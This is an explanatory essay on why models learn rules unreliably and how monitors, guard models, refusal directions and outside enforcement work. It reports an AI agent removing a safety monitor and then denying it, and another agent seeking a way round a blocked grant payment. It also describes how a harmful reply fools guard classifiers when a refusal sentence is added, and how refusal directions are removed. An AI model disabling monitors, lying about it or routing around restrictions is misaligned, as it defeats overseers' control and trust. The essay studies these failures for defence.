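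Writing a rule as absolute does not make a model treat it as absolute. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before updating the Spec, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI also warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model could learn a penalty for breaking a rule instead of a constraint against breaking it. If no training example offers more than 105 for a violation, a model with a penalty of 100 passes every one, so training puts no pressure on it to learn a constraint.

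### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Explaining why a rule exists might help a model apply it to new cases. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, although advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

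Such transfer is encouraging, but it isn't the usual outcome. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that work on Claude's character often changes its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that only some kinds of training transferred.

Giving a model the reason for a rule may also make the rule easier to argue away. Suppose the airline explains that it bans talk of the weather because passengers might take it as a forecast for their flight. A passenger then asks how fog forms. A model that has learned the reason can see that it doesn't apply here, and may answer. Answering would be sensible if the airline meant the reason to limit the rule, but a violation if it wanted the rule kept in every case. To find out whether a model has learned the rule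 or its reason, researchers would need to test it on cases that the rule covers but the reason does not. They can't tell from a general fall in misbehaviour, because in most ethical dilemmas the rule and its reason call for the same behaviour.

### Monitors

If a rule might fail inside the model, a developer can add a monitor to detect the failure. Many developers use guard models, which are separate classifiers that label requests and replies as harmful or not. Other monitors, such as Latent Guard, use the assistant's own internal states.

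Guard models can confuse refusal with safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets used to train them. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful". But a reply can contain words of refusal and still give harmful information. The datasets have almost no examples of such replies, so a guard trained on them can learn that words of refusal mean a reply is safe.

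The researchers tested nine guard models by adding only a sentence of refusal to harmful replies. For the most vulnerable guard, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the harmful replies. Three control sentences without a refusal did so for only 0.7%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences, which suggests that the training data causes the vulnerability. The guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

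Some guards also label whether a reply is a refusal. When an added sentence made these guards label a harmful reply safe, they also changed its label to refusal in only 19 to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. A guard can therefore mistake a harmful reply for a safe one without labelling it a refusal. Feng and colleagues then found and suppressed a small set of attention heads and neurons associated with the error. Across seven guards, the average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards identified genuine refusals about as well as before.

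A monitor that reads the assistant's internal states at the request avoids this error because it doesn't use the reply. But the reference averages in one such monitor, Latent Guard, leave out harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, as does the standard contrast for finding a refusal direction. A probe trained on one persona can also fail when further training gives the model a different one. Neither kind of monitor detects a harmless violation, such as the assistant's chat about fog, unless someone trains it on the rule.

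### Should recognising harm and refusing be separate?

A harm signal that is distinct from refusal gives a developer a second chance to catch a failure. In role-play jailbreaks, a monitor can often still read the harm signal at the request. If refusal and the monitor each miss 10% of harmful requests, and the misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If refusal just copies the harm signal, both miss the same requests and the figure stays at 10%. Real misses are far from independent, since Karne's monitor did much worse on the harmful requests that the model answered than on those it refused.

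The case against separation is that a detached refusal control can fail by itself. For example, when someone removes the refusal direction, the model still represents the request as harmful but complies. Tying refusal more closely to the harm signal, as *HARC* tries to do, would prevent some of these failures, but the model would also refuse more harmless requests that the signal wrongly marks as harmful.

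Those mistakes matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a harm signal responds to 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others. A model that refused whenever the signal responded would stop 95 harmful requests and refuse 1,998 harmless ones, about 21 for each harmful request it stopped. If the signal fed a separate monitor instead, the developer could send all 2,093 flagged requests for a slower check and let most of the harmless ones through. *HARC*'s mixed results on over-refusal suggest that how often a model refuses harmless requests depends on how well the training distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

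Training can also make a model's representation of refusal more compact, which may make refusal easier to remove. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. One had only its standard safety training. The other two were also trained to behave well despite disturbances that pushed them towards failure. These disturbances affected the first representation of each word in one version and the residual stream at the fourth layer in the other, a method called latent adversarial training.

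The researchers then took pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and measured how much of the difference in internal states lay along the two main axes of variation. These axes accounted for about three quarters of the difference after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the standard model and 49% in the version with disturbed word representations. This surprised them, because they had expected the disturbances to spread refusal across more axes.

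Latent adversarial training had a mixed effect on robustness. The trained model resisted removal of the standard model's refusal direction better than removal of its own. With its own direction removed, it still refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the standard model and 38% for the version with disturbed word representations. The gap between 17% and 20% could be chance, since the intervals overlap. The 38% rate is clearly higher, and the version that produced it had the least concentrated difference, which fits the idea that a more spread-out refusal is harder to remove. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three models.

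The instruction pairs also differed in both harm and refusal, so the study can't show which became more concentrated. If the training merged them, removing one direction might now weaken the model's recognition of harm along with its refusals, and a monitor that relied on the harm signal would fail too. Reading the states at the last instruction token as well as the last prompt token would help distinguish harm from refusal.

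Even a perfect link between harm and refusal would not enforce the many rules that don't depend on harm. A hospital may allow its assistant to discuss lethal doses with pharmacists, and an airline may forbid its assistant to discuss fog. In both cases the model should follow the rule it has been given rather than its estimate of harm. Refusal would have to depend on a signal for what is allowed, which no study has yet isolated.

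### Constraints outside the model

Some hard constraints can be enforced outside the model. An agent that pays research grants can't release money on one signature if the bank's software requires two, however strongly the model prefers to finish the job. The 2025 version of the Model Spec includes a plan of this kind, in which the user and the model agree on the scope of a long task before it starts, including which tools the model may use, the most it may spend and when it must stop. They record this in a form that the platform can check and enforce.

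Blocking one route may lead an agent to look for another, as Gemma 4 12B did when its grant payment lacked a signature. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 Model Spec now tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, but the model must follow that rule by itself too. Outside enforcement works best for actions that software can recognise, such as payments and deletions. Rules about what an assistant may say are much harder to enforce, because something has to read each reply and judge whether it breaks the rule.
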